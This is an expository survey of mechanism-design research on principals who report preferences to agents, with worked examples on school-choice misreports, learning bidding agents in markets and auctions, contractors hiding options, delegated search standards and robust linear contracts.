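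Li also found that most mistakes disappeared when people took turns choosing from the remaining prizes instead of submitting a ranking in advance. This fits either explanation, because people who can see what is available don't have to understand a ranking mechanism or risk disappointment over a long shot. It suggests that a principal could reduce such mistakes by asking the agent what it can deliver before she says what she wants, provided that the agent answers fully.

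Misreports can affect others, even when they don't harm the applicant. Hungarian applicants who gave up a waiver they would have won left it to someone else, typically from a poorer family, and Shorrer and Sóvágó find that this increased the number of students who went to college. Harmless omissions can also mislead people who read the lists as a record of what applicants want. Artemov and colleagues show that estimates of students' preferences go wrong if researchers assume that everyone reported truthfully. They recommend assuming only that the final match is stable, meaning roughly that no student missed a place she preferred and had high enough priority to get.

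### When informed applicants gain by misreporting

The Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, rewards misreporting. Each school first considers only the applicants who ranked it first, and its offers to them are final. Applicants who ranked it second compete for the remaining seats. A student who ranks too competitive a school first can therefore miss a place at another school that would have taken her if she had ranked it first.

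Say three schools are worth 10, 6 and 3 to a student. The best one would admit her by lottery with probability 0.2. The middle one is certain to take her if she ranks it first, but with probability f it fills up in the first round. The third always has room. If she ranks them honestly, she expects

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (3f + 6(1 − f)) = 6.8 − 2.4f.

If she puts the middle school first, she gets 6 for certain, so misreporting is better for her if f is above one third. It is also an obvious manipulation in Troyan and Morrill's sense, because it raises her worst case from 3 to 6. Under deferred acceptance, the middle school would still take her after the best one rejected her, if she had high enough priority there. She would then expect 6.8 from an honest list, and knowing f would not help her.

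Under the Boston mechanism, a student can gain a lot from knowing f. A student who knows that the middle school will fill up gains 1.6 by misreporting, while one who wrongly believes this loses 0.8. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez argued in 2008 that the mechanism is unfair because it gives this advantage to sophisticated students, as *Playing on a Level Field* (2018) recounts.

Many families seem to have lacked the knowledge they needed. Che and colleagues report that, under Boston's old system, 13% of applicants used their top two choices on schools with more first-choice applicants than seats, even though they had no special priority at the first. The second-choice school was already full by the second round, so that choice was wasted. Of these applicants, 23% got no place in the main round, and the authorities later assigned them to schools with empty seats. The families may not have known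 which schools would be oversubscribed, so this is stronger evidence of poor information than of poor reasoning. In New Haven, which used a similar mechanism, researchers asked families to estimate their chances. The estimates were often systematically wrong, and families who based their lists on them ended up substantially worse off.

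## When other parties react to the report

A student's list does not change the lists that other families submit, but rivals in a market respond to what a principal's agent does. A report that changes her agent's conduct can therefore change the rivals' conduct too. She may then gain by misreporting even if the agent does its best for her according to the values she reports. The honesty theorem for loyal agents does not cover this case because it assumes that her report affects neither what is feasible nor what each output is worth to her.

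### Two firms and their software

In Kolumbus and Nisan's game, each user enters her parameters, such as her production cost, into a learning agent once, and the agents then play many rounds. Each agent tries to maximise its user's payoff under the parameters she entered, while she cares about her payoff under the true ones. The agents are regret-minimising, so in the long run each does at least as well, measured by the parameters its user entered, as it would have by repeating any single action.

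In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. An agent told that the unit cost is x₁ does best to make (1 − q₂ − x₁)/2 units. The average play of such agents settles where each is responding optimally to the other, which gives

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3,

and the same formula with the subscripts swapped gives q₂.

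| Costs reported by the owner and her rival | Her output | His output | Price | Her profit | His profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both honest) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

The owner makes her agent produce too much when she understates her cost. If her rival's output stayed at 1/6, her agent would make 11/48 units and she would earn about 1/42, less than the 1/36 she gets by being honest. She gains because her rival's agent cuts its output to 1/8, which keeps the price from falling as far. Within-range regret, which holds other parties' conduct fixed, is zero for the honest owner even though she can gain by misreporting.

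Her rival can do the same. If he reports x₂, her best report is (2 − x₂)/4, and the same formula gives his best report to hers. Each report is the best response to the other only when both are 2/5. Each firm then earns 1/50, which is less than if both had reported honestly. But if she alone switched to an honest report, she would earn only about 1/56.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in markets of this kind, misreporting never raises the equilibrium price. It doesn't raise either firm's profit as long as both keep producing, but a firm with much lower costs can gain by driving out the other. Suppose her cost is 0.3 and her rival's is 0.6. If both report honestly, she earns about 0.111. If she reports 0.2, his agent stops producing, and she earns 0.12 even though the price falls from 0.63 to 0.60. Both firms reporting honestly is an equilibrium only if one would produce nothing anyway, or if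 both have zero costs, which they cannot understate.

### When misreporting helps both sides

In another of their games, both users end up better off by misreporting. One user's agent chooses a row and the other's chooses a column. The row user's true payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

The column user prefers right if the row agent plays top, and left if it plays bottom. Bottom is better for the row user in either column, so if she is honest, her agent always plays bottom. The column agent learns to play left, and the row user gets 2.

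Now suppose she claims that top left is worth 5 to her instead of 1. Her agent then plays top half the time, and the column agent plays left only a quarter of the time. Her true average payoff rises to 3, and by exaggerating further she can bring it close to 3.5. The column user can then gain by reporting that top left is worth almost 4 to him instead of 3. The agents end up playing top right nearly all the time, which gives her about 3 and him about 4. Both do better than if both had been honest.

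The row user would like to commit to top, because the column user's best response is right, which would give her 3. If she reports honestly, her agent can't keep that commitment, because bottom always gives her a higher payoff. When one player commits first and the other then chooses a best response, economists call the result the Stackelberg outcome. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and the Stackelberg outcome differs from the outcome of honest reports, that player has a reason to misreport. The theorem assumes that she can enter a wide enough range of payoffs. She enters payoffs that make her preferred commitment look best whatever the other player does, so her agent plays it every round and the other agent learns to respond to it. The understated cost of 3/8 works the same way, because it leads the owner's agent to produce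 1/4, the output she would choose if she could commit first.

In games where the players' interests are opposed, misreporting may gain them nothing. In a variant of matching pennies, users who report honestly get 1/5 and 1/3. If the first user understates her largest payoff, the other agent more often plays the column she prefers, and she gets 1/3. If both understate a payoff, they can get 1/4 and 1/2. But each then has a reason to change the report again, and once neither has a reason to, they get 1/5 and 1/3 again. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the same happens in every two-by-two game of this type.

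### Why the safe auction changes

Second-price auctions may no longer make honest reporting safe when learning agents do the bidding. Kolumbus and Nisan study agents that use multiplicative weights, a common algorithm that shifts probability towards bids that would have done well in the past. Suppose one user reports a value of 1 and the other 0.5. The first user's agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and win every time. From then on, the losing agent earns nothing from any bid, so the algorithm doesn't favour high bids and the agent keeps making low ones as well. In their simulation, the winner pays only about 0.27 on average.

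A user who values the item at 0.4 can take advantage of this. She always loses if she reports honestly against a rival who reports 0.5, but if she reports 1, she wins and gains about 0.13 per auction.

In a first-price auction, a losing agent can win by bidding slightly more than the winner, so the bids rise until they reach the lower of the two reported values. The user who reported the higher value wins at about that price. For the users, this works just like an ordinary second-price auction, so they can safely report their true values.

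Both results depend on how the agents learn. The first-price proof covers agents that rarely repeat bids that have clearly done worse than others, and it assumes that their average play converges. Some other regret-minimising agents can settle on much lower prices. The second-price result fails if the agents begin with a long period of random bidding, because they then learn to bid their users' reported values. Both results reverse if the software bids the reported value, as in Dube's example. A user who knows the auction's rules but not her agent's algorithm therefore can't tell whether she should report her value honestly.

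### Instructions as commitments

The idea that a person can gain by giving an agent instructions that differ from her wishes is much older than bidding software. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces commitment devices to the economist Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960, and gives the example of a player who hands a game to an agent with irreversible instructions. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls getting the idea as a graduate student from reviews of a game theory book he had not read. He wrote in his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength".

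Suppose a woman is selling a boat that is worth 100 to her. Her agent settles on a price halfway between the value she reports and the most the buyer would pay, and it won't sell for less than the reported value. If the buyer would pay 160, she gets 130 by reporting honestly and 150 by claiming a value of 140. But if the buyer would pay only 120, she gets 110 by reporting honestly and loses the sale by making the false claim. She does better on average with the false claim only if the chance that the buyer would pay 160 is above one third. She must also be unable to change the reported value later, or the buyer could wait for her to lower it.

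Other parties can respond to a report only if they learn of it or see its effects. In the two-firm market, the rival's agent never sees the owner's report, but it sees her output each round and adjusts the rival's output in response. If the firms chose their outputs only once, a secret report could not change the rival's output.

### Misreporting in bargaining

Related research concerns people who report their utilities to a bargaining rule. The Nash bargaining solution divides a good to maximise the product of the two sides' reported gains. Suppose one person's utility from a share x is √x, and the other's utility equals his share, 1 − x. Maximising √x(1 − x) gives the first person one third. If she claims that her utility is simply x, the rule maximises x(1 − x) and gives her half. Her true utility makes her risk-averse, since she would rather have half the good for certain than an even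 chance of all or none of it. The rule gives a smaller share to a person who reports more risk aversion.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that each bargainer's dominant strategy is to claim to be as little risk-averse as the rules allow, so neither needs to know anything about the other. When they are dividing a single good and can report only risk aversion or risk neutrality, both claim to be risk-neutral and they split the good equally.

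That changes if people can also claim to like risk. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) gives an example in which honest reports lead to the same one-third and two-thirds split. With the wider range of reports, no single report is always best, and the first person's equilibrium share can be anything from a quarter to a half. A person who can commit to a report first can choose the division she likes best within that range.

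With several goods, people can also misreport which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that one possible equilibrium outcome is the division people would reach by trading at market prices with equal incomes. Strategic misreporting can thus lead to a reasonable outcome, but Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, notes that some outcomes may be inefficient and that no report is dominant, so each person's best report depends on what the others report.

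### Predicting the responses

When other parties react to the report, the outcomes available to the principal depend on them as well as on her agent. She may therefore not know what a report will get her, even if she knows everything her agent can do.

In the two-firm market, suppose the owner's cost is 1/2 and she understates it by δ. As long as both firms keep producing, her profit changes by

δ(x₂ − 2δ)/9,

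so she gains only if her rival's reported cost, x₂, is more than twice her understatement. Reporting 3/8 is therefore a mistake if he reports less than 1/4. If he reports 0.1, the price falls to about 0.49 and she sells at a loss. It is also a mistake if he reports more than about 0.73, because he would then produce little or nothing even if she were honest. A smaller understatement is safer, but it also gains her less when his cost is high enough for a larger one to pay.

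She also has to consider whether her rival will react. If he has already signed contracts to supply exactly 1/6, she loses slightly more by reporting 3/8 than she would have gained if he had responded. The report is therefore worth making only if she is at least 53% sure that he will respond.

Similar risks arise in auctions. In the second-price auction, the user who values an item at 0.4 can profit by exaggerating only if her rival reports less than 0.8, because the average price is at least about half his report. Kolumbus and Nisan also examine a first-price auction for two advertising slots, in which both users value a click at 1. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value possible and gets about 0.83, while the other reports about 0.54 and gets about 0.5. Each would rather be the one who exaggerates, but both lose money if they both exaggerate.

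Watching how other parties respond may not teach a principal enough to steer them. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a player who chooses an action each round against a regret-minimising opponent. Earlier work had shown that she can usually secure almost the full Stackelberg payoff if she knows the opponent's payoffs. The paper proves that she cannot always do so without that knowledge. It constructs two games that differ only in the opponent's payoffs and shows that, whatever method she uses, some regret-minimising opponent will keep her below the Stackelberg payoff by a fixed amount per round in one of them.

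If she knows enough about how the opponent learns, she can do better by experimenting to estimate its payoffs and then committing to an action that allows for errors in the estimate. But according to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially against opponents that are slow to forget. Even a good estimate may not be enough, since *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that small differences in the opponent's payoffs can make arbitrarily large differences to hers. A user who enters one report at the start is in an even worse position, because she can't experiment.

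Even if she knew everyone's payoffs and reports, she might not be able to predict the result. The two-firm market has only one outcome on which regret-minimising agents can settle, but Kolumbus and Nisan prove that whenever a game has more than one such outcome, some regret-minimising agents never settle, and their average play keeps moving from one outcome to another.

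## Agents that hide outputs

A self-serving contractor ignores what the client says she wants, so no report can make it deliver a loft conversion. Her report matters more if the contractor needs her approval before it builds. The contractor then proposes one plan, and she either accepts it or gets nothing.

If she follows her true preferences and accepts anything better than nothing, the contractor proposes the extension and she gets 6. When the beams could bear a loft, the contractor tells her nothing false but doesn't mention the loft, so she misses out on 4 without knowing it.

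The client could instead announce that she would rather have no plan than the extension. This is a misreport, because the extension is worth 6 to her. But the contractor can no longer earn anything by proposing it, so it proposes the loft whenever it can, for a profit of 2. The client now expects 10p, which is more than 6 if p is above 0.6, but she gives up the extension whenever the beams are weak.

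She can reduce that cost by accepting the extension some of the time. Suppose she will accept any loft, but an extension only with probability 1/4. Proposing the extension then earns the contractor 8 × 1/4 = 2 on average, the same as the loft. If it settles ties in her favour (a probability just under 1/4 would remove the tie), it proposes the loft when it can, and she expects

10p + 6 × 1/4 × (1 − p) = 10p + 1.5(1 − p).

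This is more than 6 if p is above 9/17, or about 0.53. A client who valued the extension at 0 could behave like this without contradicting herself, so this standard also amounts to understating its value.

| Announced standard | Loft feasible | Loft not feasible | Average if p = 0.5 | Average if p = 0.55 | Average if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both plans | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accept only the loft | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5.5 | 8 |
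| Accept the extension with probability 1/4 | 10 | 1.5 | 5.75 | 6.18 | 8.3 |

She has to know the contractor's profits to set the probability. If the contractor earned only 1 from the loft, it would propose the extension every time, and she would average 1.5 whatever the state of the beams. Refusing the extension outright works as long as the contractor earns anything from the loft.

### Keeping to the standard

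Both harsher standards require the client to commit, because once the contractor has proposed the extension, she would rather take it than get nothing. A contractor that expects her to give in will propose the extension even when it could build the loft. The lottery has the same weakness, because she will want to ignore any draw that requires her to refuse.

She may also want to relax the standard after the contractor says it has nothing to propose. *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (Li, 2023) studies a principal who announces each period which projects she will permit but cannot commit to what she will permit later. The agent can choose a permitted project or stay silent and wait for the next announcement.

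Suppose the client permits only the loft this month. If she hears nothing, she concludes that the beams are weak and permits the extension next month. A contractor that could build either plan chooses between a payoff of 2 now and 8 next month. If it values a payoff next month at more than a quarter of the same payoff today, it stays silent, and she can't infer anything about the beams from its silence.

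Holding out longer doesn't solve the problem. Li proves that if the agent is patient enough, and any project might turn out to be the only feasible one, the only equilibrium outcome is that the principal permits everything at the start and the agent takes its favourite. If she held out, each silent period would make her less hopeful of an agreement, until she preferred permitting everything to waiting. But the order of moves may matter. Li mentions a model by Vasundhara Mallick and Ece Teoman in which the agent proposes first in each period, and the principal can sometimes do as well as if she could commit.

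A principal who can commit to a timetable can do much better. Suppose the client permits only the loft for 14 months and the extension after that, and the contractor discounts the future by 10% a month. The extension's profit of 8, delayed by 14 months, is worth only 1.83 to the contractor today, so it proposes the loft immediately if it can. If the beams are weak, the client waits 14 months for an extension. If she discounts by only 1% a month, that extension is still worth 5.21 to her today, and she does better with the timetable than by accepting both plans whenever p is above about 0.16. If she is as impatient as the contractor, it is worth only 1.37, slightly less than she gets from the lottery. Delay deters the contractor much as random refusal does, but she loses little from it only if she is the more patient of the two.

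Armstrong and Vickers find it hard to imagine a principal committing to a lottery in practice. Guo and Shmaya reply with a case from a 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers. An employee knew several ways to cut the energy costs of a heater but could advocate only one. Division headquarters decided on projects costing less than $1 million. Projects costing between $1 million and $10 million went to a corporate committee and needed enthusiastic support from managers who cared more about new markets than about cutting costs. The employee proposed a small project. The extra layer of approval made larger projects less likely to be approved without anyone drawing lots, and employees could learn the odds by watching what happened to other people's proposals.

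### Which projects to permit

The client had only two plans to consider. Armstrong and Vickers work out the best standard when there may be many. The agent has a random number of projects, and each project's payoffs, v for the principal and u for the agent, are an independent draw from a distribution she knows. She can verify both payoffs of the project the agent proposes, but she never sees the others. The best standard that uses no lottery has the form

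permit the project if v ≥ r(u).

If the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the principal should refuse some that would benefit her. She loses little by refusing a project that is barely better than nothing, and the refusal may lead the agent to propose one she values much more. The threshold r(u) rises with the agent's payoff u, because the agent can prefer a high-payoff project to many others and propose it instead of them. The threshold starts at r(0) = 0, since a project that earns the agent nothing doesn't keep the agent from proposing a better one.

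At the threshold, the project is worth exactly as much to her as what she would expect to get by refusing it. That expectation covers the agent's next-best permitted project and the chance that it has none. Suppose v is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and u anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of each other, and the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The condition then gives

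r(u) = μu / (4 + μu).

If the agent has four projects on average, the principal should require a payoff of at least 1/2 from a project that earns the agent the maximum of 1, and at least 1/3 from one that earns the agent 1/2. The minimum for the project that earns the agent 1 falls to 1/5 if the average is one project and rises to 9/10 if it is 36.

The same calculation applies to the competition authority that cares about total welfare. If v is consumers' gain from a merger and u is the firms' gain, the authority truly favours any merger with v + u above zero. With these distributions and an average of four possible mergers, its best standard is to permit exactly those that leave consumers no worse off. The standard should be more lenient if the average is lower and stricter if it is higher.

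The principal should sometimes set a looser standard when the agent has more projects. Suppose an agent usually has no project but occasionally has two. The principal's standard matters only when there are two, so she should refuse some projects that would benefit her. If the agent had one more project in every case, it would usually have exactly one, and she should permit nearly everything that benefits her.

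The discussion so far assumes that the agent has its projects from the start. If it has to put effort into finding them, a strict standard can discourage it from looking. Armstrong and Vickers find that the principal may then do better to permit some projects that harm her, because this gives the agent more reason to search. In that case, she benefits from reporting that she is easier to please than she really is.

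### Preparing for the worst case

A principal facing a new kind of decision may have no idea how likely different projects are. Guo and Shmaya assume she knows only the range of possible payoffs. Her regret is the difference between the payoff from her best available project and the payoff she expects under her standard. She wants to keep the largest possible regret as small as she can.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent may propose only one project. Consider a project worth 1/2 to the principal and 1 to the agent. If she accepts it, the agent may be hiding a project worth 1 to her, in which case she gets 1/2 less than she could have. If she refuses it, it may have been the only project available, and she would again lose 1/2. No standard without a lottery can guarantee a smaller loss, and accepting any project worth at least 1/2 to her keeps the loss to at most 1/2.

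A lottery helps if every project earns the agent at least some minimum m above zero. If projects can be worth as little as 0 to the principal, her smallest worst-case regret is

R = (1 − m) / (2 − m).

The principal accepts any project worth at least 1 − R to her, and accepts any other with probability m/u, where u is what the project would earn the agent. Proposing any project below the cut-off then earns the agent m on average, so it is willing to propose whichever of them she likes best. If m is 1/2, R is 1/3, so she always accepts a project worth at least 2/3 to her, and accepts a lesser one half the time if it would earn the agent 1. The client's probability of 1/4 comes from the same formula, since the loft earns the contractor 2 and the extension earns him 8.

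For the client, however, this lottery does not reduce the worst case. When the beams are weak, it leaves her 4.5 short of the extension's full value, whereas accepting both plans never leaves her more than 4 short. She can do better if the contractor may submit both plans together. Suppose she announces these rules:

- if it submits only the extension, she accepts with probability 11/17;
- if it submits both plans, she chooses the extension with probability 9/17 and the loft with probability 8/17.

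The contractor expects about 5.18 whether or not it hides the loft, so it has no reason to hide it. She expects 7.88 when the loft is feasible and 3.88 when it is not. Both are 2.12 less than she would get from her best feasible plan, so her largest possible regret falls from 4 to 2.12. In Guo and Shmaya's model, allowing several proposals cuts the worst-case regret from 1/2 to 1/4 when payoffs can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent only needs to propose two projects to achieve this, the principal's favourite and the one the agent would do best by submitting alone.

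These rules require her to choose the extension more than half the time even though the agent has also proposed the loft. If she can commit to rejecting every proposal but not to choosing the worse of two, she can do no better than when the agent proposes one project. The protection also lowers her expected payoff. She would expect more from accepting both plans if p is below 9/17, and more from the lottery she started with if p is above 9/17. The rules suit a client who cannot estimate p.

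### When one feasible set contains another

Gan and Li allow the agent to disclose any of its options and the principal to choose among them, by lottery if she likes. They assume that the possible feasible sets are nested, so that a more capable agent can do everything a less capable one can. The client's problem meets this assumption, because a contractor with strong beams can still build the extension.

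If the client knew that the beams were strong, she could announce that she will choose the loft if the contractor submits both plans and refuse everything otherwise. The contractor would comply, since it would earn 2 instead of nothing. Gan and Li call this a "shoot-the-agent" mechanism. A principal who knows F can make the agent disclose everything by threatening the harshest outcome she can impose without its help. She then only has to leave the agent no worse off than that punishment would.

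When the principal doesn't know the agent's feasible set F, she can't tell an agent that is hiding an option from one that doesn't have it, so any punishment for hiding would fall on both. An agent with a larger feasible set can always pass for one with a smaller set, so it must expect to earn at least as much as that agent. With nested sets, this is essentially the only constraint on the principal.

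The constraint matters when the agent would earn less from having more options. If the client knew F, the contractor would earn 8 when the beams were weak and 2 when they were strong, so a contractor with strong beams would want to hide them. Gan and Li prove that, at each level of capability, the principal does best either to act as if she knew F or to hold the agent's reward flat so that the agent gains nothing by hiding options. She needs at most one flat stretch for each stretch over which the known-F reward falls. Moving the reward closer to its known-F level always helps her, so she departs from that level only as far as she must to get the agent to disclose its options.

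For the client, this means giving the contractor the same expected profit, w, whatever the state of the beams, with w somewhere between 2 and 8. If the beams are weak, she accepts the extension with probability w/8, which is worth 3w/4 to her. If they are strong, she mixes the two plans so that the contractor expects w, and gets 10 − 2(w − 2)/3 herself. On average she expects

p(10 − 2(w − 2)/3) + (1 − p)(3w/4).

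This expression rises with w if p is below 9/17 and falls if p is above it. She should therefore set w = 8 (always accept the extension) in the first case and w = 2 (accept it with probability 1/4) in the second. Without delays or payments, no rule she could commit to would give her a higher average than the better of these two standards.

A company's board can face the same problem with its CEO. Suppose success brings in 100, and a CEO who shirks still succeeds 20% of the time. Carrying out a business plan costs the CEO 10 in effort, which the board cannot observe, so it has to offer a bonus for success. A plan that succeeds half the time requires a bonus of 33.3, which leaves the CEO with 6.7 on average after the cost of effort. A plan that succeeds 70% of the time requires a bonus of 20 and leaves the CEO with 4, so the CEO would rather hide it.

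Suppose the board holds the CEO's reward at 5. It approves the weaker plan only three times out of four, and it adds a fixed salary of 1 to the bonus for the better one. A CEO with the better plan then no longer gains by hiding it. Looking at either decision alone, a board might think it wasteful, since the first means sometimes rejecting a profitable plan and the second means sometimes paying a salary that does nothing to encourage effort.

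Gan and Li also show that a principal never loses by having more options she can use without the agent. Suppose another builder could give the client an extension worth 5 to her. She then loses only 1 instead of 6 by turning down the contractor's extension, so her refusal is easier to believe. Accepting only the loft from the contractor gives her 10p + 5(1 − p), which is more than 6 if p is above 0.2.

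The nesting assumption is restrictive. It fails if one contractor can build lofts but not basements and another can do the reverse. Neither could pass for the other, but the principal could not rank them by capability, and Gan and Li's characterisation of the best rule would not apply.

### How much of the best outcome a standard can secure

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies how much a principal loses by relying on an agent. The agent draws n possible solutions independently from the same distribution and proposes one. The benchmark is the payoff the principal would expect if she could see all n and pick her favourite. However badly the agent's preferences conflict with hers, she can get at least half that payoff by announcing a suitable minimum value, θ.

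She sets θ so that the best of the n solutions is worth more than θ to her exactly half the time. (If the distribution has gaps or lumps, the minimum needs slightly more care.) Two facts then give the result:

1. Half the time, at least one solution passes, and the agent proposes one worth at least θ. This gives her at least θ/2 on average.
2. When a solution passes, there is at least an even chance that no other does, in which case the agent has to propose it. She therefore collects, on average, at least half the amount by which the best solution exceeds θ.

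Together these come to at least half the expected value of the best solution.

The argument comes from prophet inequalities, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one. A gambler with a fixed minimum takes the first prize that meets it. The agent proposes the passing solution it likes best, which is the first to pass when solutions are lined up in the agent's order of preference, so the two problems are the same. If the agent's payoffs are unrelated to the principal's, the guarantee rises from half to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. It approaches 74.5% for large n if the principal can also see the agent's payoff and sets a higher minimum for solutions that the agent likes better.

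Suppose a contractor considers ten plans, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to the client, and its preferences are the exact opposite of hers. If she accepted any plan, she would get the worst one, worth 0.91 on average, while the best averages 9.09. If she accepts only plans worth at least 9.33, she gets at least 4.67 on average. A minimum of 8 would be much better here, because at least one plan meets it 89% of the time, which gives her at least 7.14 on average. The value of θ in the proof works for every distribution, so it need not be the best for any particular one.

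These guarantees depend on the principal seeing what a proposed solution is worth to her. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) studies a principal who cannot. For instance, a health service can decide which treatments doctors may use, but only the doctor knows which one suits the patient. Suppose each of ten treatments independently has a 10% chance of being worth 1 to the health service and is otherwise worth 0. The doctor always uses the permitted treatment that pays the doctor most. The right treatment would give the health service 0.65 on average, but every list of permitted treatments gives it 0.1. The gap grows with more treatments, so no fixed share of the best outcome is guaranteed. However, if the treatments' values are independent, the health service can get at least a third of what the best list would give by permitting only treatments towards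 which the doctor's bias is below a set limit.

### What the principal has to know

The models differ in what the principal knows about F beforehand and about the agent's payoffs.

| Work | What she knows about F beforehand | What she knows about the agent's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Vickers | How likely each number of projects is, and the distribution of their payoffs | Their distribution, and the payoff of the project it proposes |
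| Guo and Shmaya | Only the range of possible payoffs | Their range, and the payoff of each project it proposes |
| Gan and Li | That the possible sets are nested, and how likely each is | The payoff of every option it could disclose |
| Kleinberg and Kleinberg | How many solutions the agent examines, and the distribution of their value to her | Nothing, for the guarantee of one half |
| Li | Every project that might be feasible, and how likely each feasible set is | The payoff of every project |

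Gan and Li's principal needs to know less than the table suggests. She needs the probabilities to find her best rule, but not to limit her search to rules with their two-part form. For any other rule, some two-part rule does at least as well whatever the probabilities are.

Mistakes about these facts can leave the client much worse off. Suppose she sets a minimum of 9.33 because she thinks the contractor considers ten plans, but it considers only two. At least one plan meets the minimum only 13% of the time, and she gets about 1.25 on average. She would have averaged 3.33 by accepting any plan, even from a contractor whose preferences were the opposite of hers.

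The client doesn't have to know every output, though. When she told the compromise contractor that she valued the extension less than she did, she risked ending up with a conservatory she had never considered. With a right of refusal and a minimum value, she can judge an unfamiliar plan when the contractor proposes it, and at worst she gets nothing.

### Learning from repeated jobs

If the principal has no idea of the likely value of the solutions, she can't choose a sensible minimum for a single job. She gets nothing if it is too high, and the agent can hide everything good if it is too low. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) notes that with one agent and no such knowledge, her share of the best outcome can be arbitrarily small. Guo and Shmaya can still offer a guarantee because they measure her loss as an amount rather than a share,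 on a scale whose limits she knows.

A principal who deals with the same agent many times can learn what to ask for. For example, a firm may regularly hire through an online labour platform such as Upwork. The firm wants good workers, while the platform may prefer to recommend fast ones, who are soon free for another job. The firm can require certificates, see whom the platform recommends, and adjust its requirements for the next job.

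Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare the principal's total payoff over many rounds with what she would have earned using the best fixed standard. If the agent thinks only about the current round, the principal's average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, even when the value of each solution varies at random.

An agent that looks ahead can prevent the principal from learning what it can produce. Suppose a landlord with many similar houses hires the same contractor for each one, and at first accepts only lofts. The contractor can propose nothing for the first few houses. This gives up 2 on each, but it may convince her that lofts are impossible, and the contractor would then earn 8 on every later house. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that if the agent cares about later rounds as much as the current one, no method of setting standards can guarantee that the principal's average loss will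 shrink to zero.

If the agent discounts the future, the principal can respond by waiting before she acts on what she has seen. By the time the agent's silence would lead her to relax the standard, the extra profit is worth too little to make up for the job it gave up. This works only if the agent loses something by staying silent. If an acceptable solution earns it almost nothing, it loses almost nothing by hiding that solution, and the principal's losses can keep growing in proportion to the number of jobs.

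## Objectives written for the known outputs

A client who can refuse a plan gets to judge it before the contractor builds anything, but many principals must announce in advance what they will pay for, or what the agent should aim at, and then accept the result. Such a principal will probably choose an objective that works well on the outputs she knows, but that objective can fail badly if the agent finds others.

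### Paying for results

Suppose a principal can see what an agent produces but not how. She knows of one action it can take, producing 100 for certain at a cost of 25 to itself. Both parties care only about their average payoffs, and she cannot pay it a negative amount. If she offers a bonus of 25 for an output of 100, the agent just breaks even by working. Assuming it settles ties in her favour, it works and she keeps 75.

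But the agent may also have a shortcut that costs it nothing and produces 100 with probability 1%, and 0 otherwise. The shortcut earns the agent 0.25 on average, more than it gets from working, so the agent takes it and the principal's average payoff falls to 0.75.

The principal is safer offering the agent half of whatever it produces. Working then earns the agent 50 − 25 = 25, so it will choose another action only if that action earns it at least 25. No action has a negative cost, so she must pay at least 25 on average. She keeps as much as she pays, so she also gets at least 25, whatever unknown actions exist. She cannot count on more, because the agent would prefer a costless action that always produced slightly over 50, which would leave her with about 25.

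| Pay rule | Her payoff if the agent has only the known action | If it also has the shortcut | Her worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 25 for an output of 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Half of output | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Bonus of 50 for an output of 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, works out the best share in general. Suppose the known action has expected output E and costs the agent c. With a share α, the agent can secure αE − c, and the principal keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit she pays. Her guarantee is therefore

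((1 − α)/α)(αE − c) = E + c − αE − c/α.

The product of αE and c/α is always cE, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at α = √(c/E). Each is then √(cE), and the guarantee becomes

E + c − 2√(cE) = (√E − √c)².

With E = 100 and c = 25, the best share is one half and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25.

A principal who knows several actions should base the share on the one with the largest √E − √c, which may not have the largest surplus. Suppose the agent can also produce 64 at a cost of 4. That action has a surplus of 60, against 75 for the original one, but it guarantees the principal (8 − 2)² = 36, and the best share falls to a quarter.

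No other pay rule guarantees more than the best share. In the original example, suppose the principal pays W for an output of 100, with W above 25 so that the agent is willing to work, and pays nothing for an output of zero. The agent earns W − 25 by working. A costless shortcut that produces 100 with probability just above 1 − 25/W, and otherwise nothing, would earn it slightly more. She would then get about

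(1 − 25/W)(100 − W) = 125 − W − 2500/W,

which is never more than 25. Paying something for zero output would only lower this figure.

The bonus of 50 gives the same guarantee as the half share, so the problem with the smaller bonus was its size. It left the agent no profit from the known action, so almost any other action could tempt it away. Carroll shows that linear rules, which pay a fixed share of output, are the only optimal ones if every known action that takes effort could produce any level of output. His general proof takes any pay rule and draws a straight line that is never below the rule's graph and touches the graph, or a chord of it, at the worst case. Paying according to this line never gives the agent less, and the principal's guarantee is at least as good.

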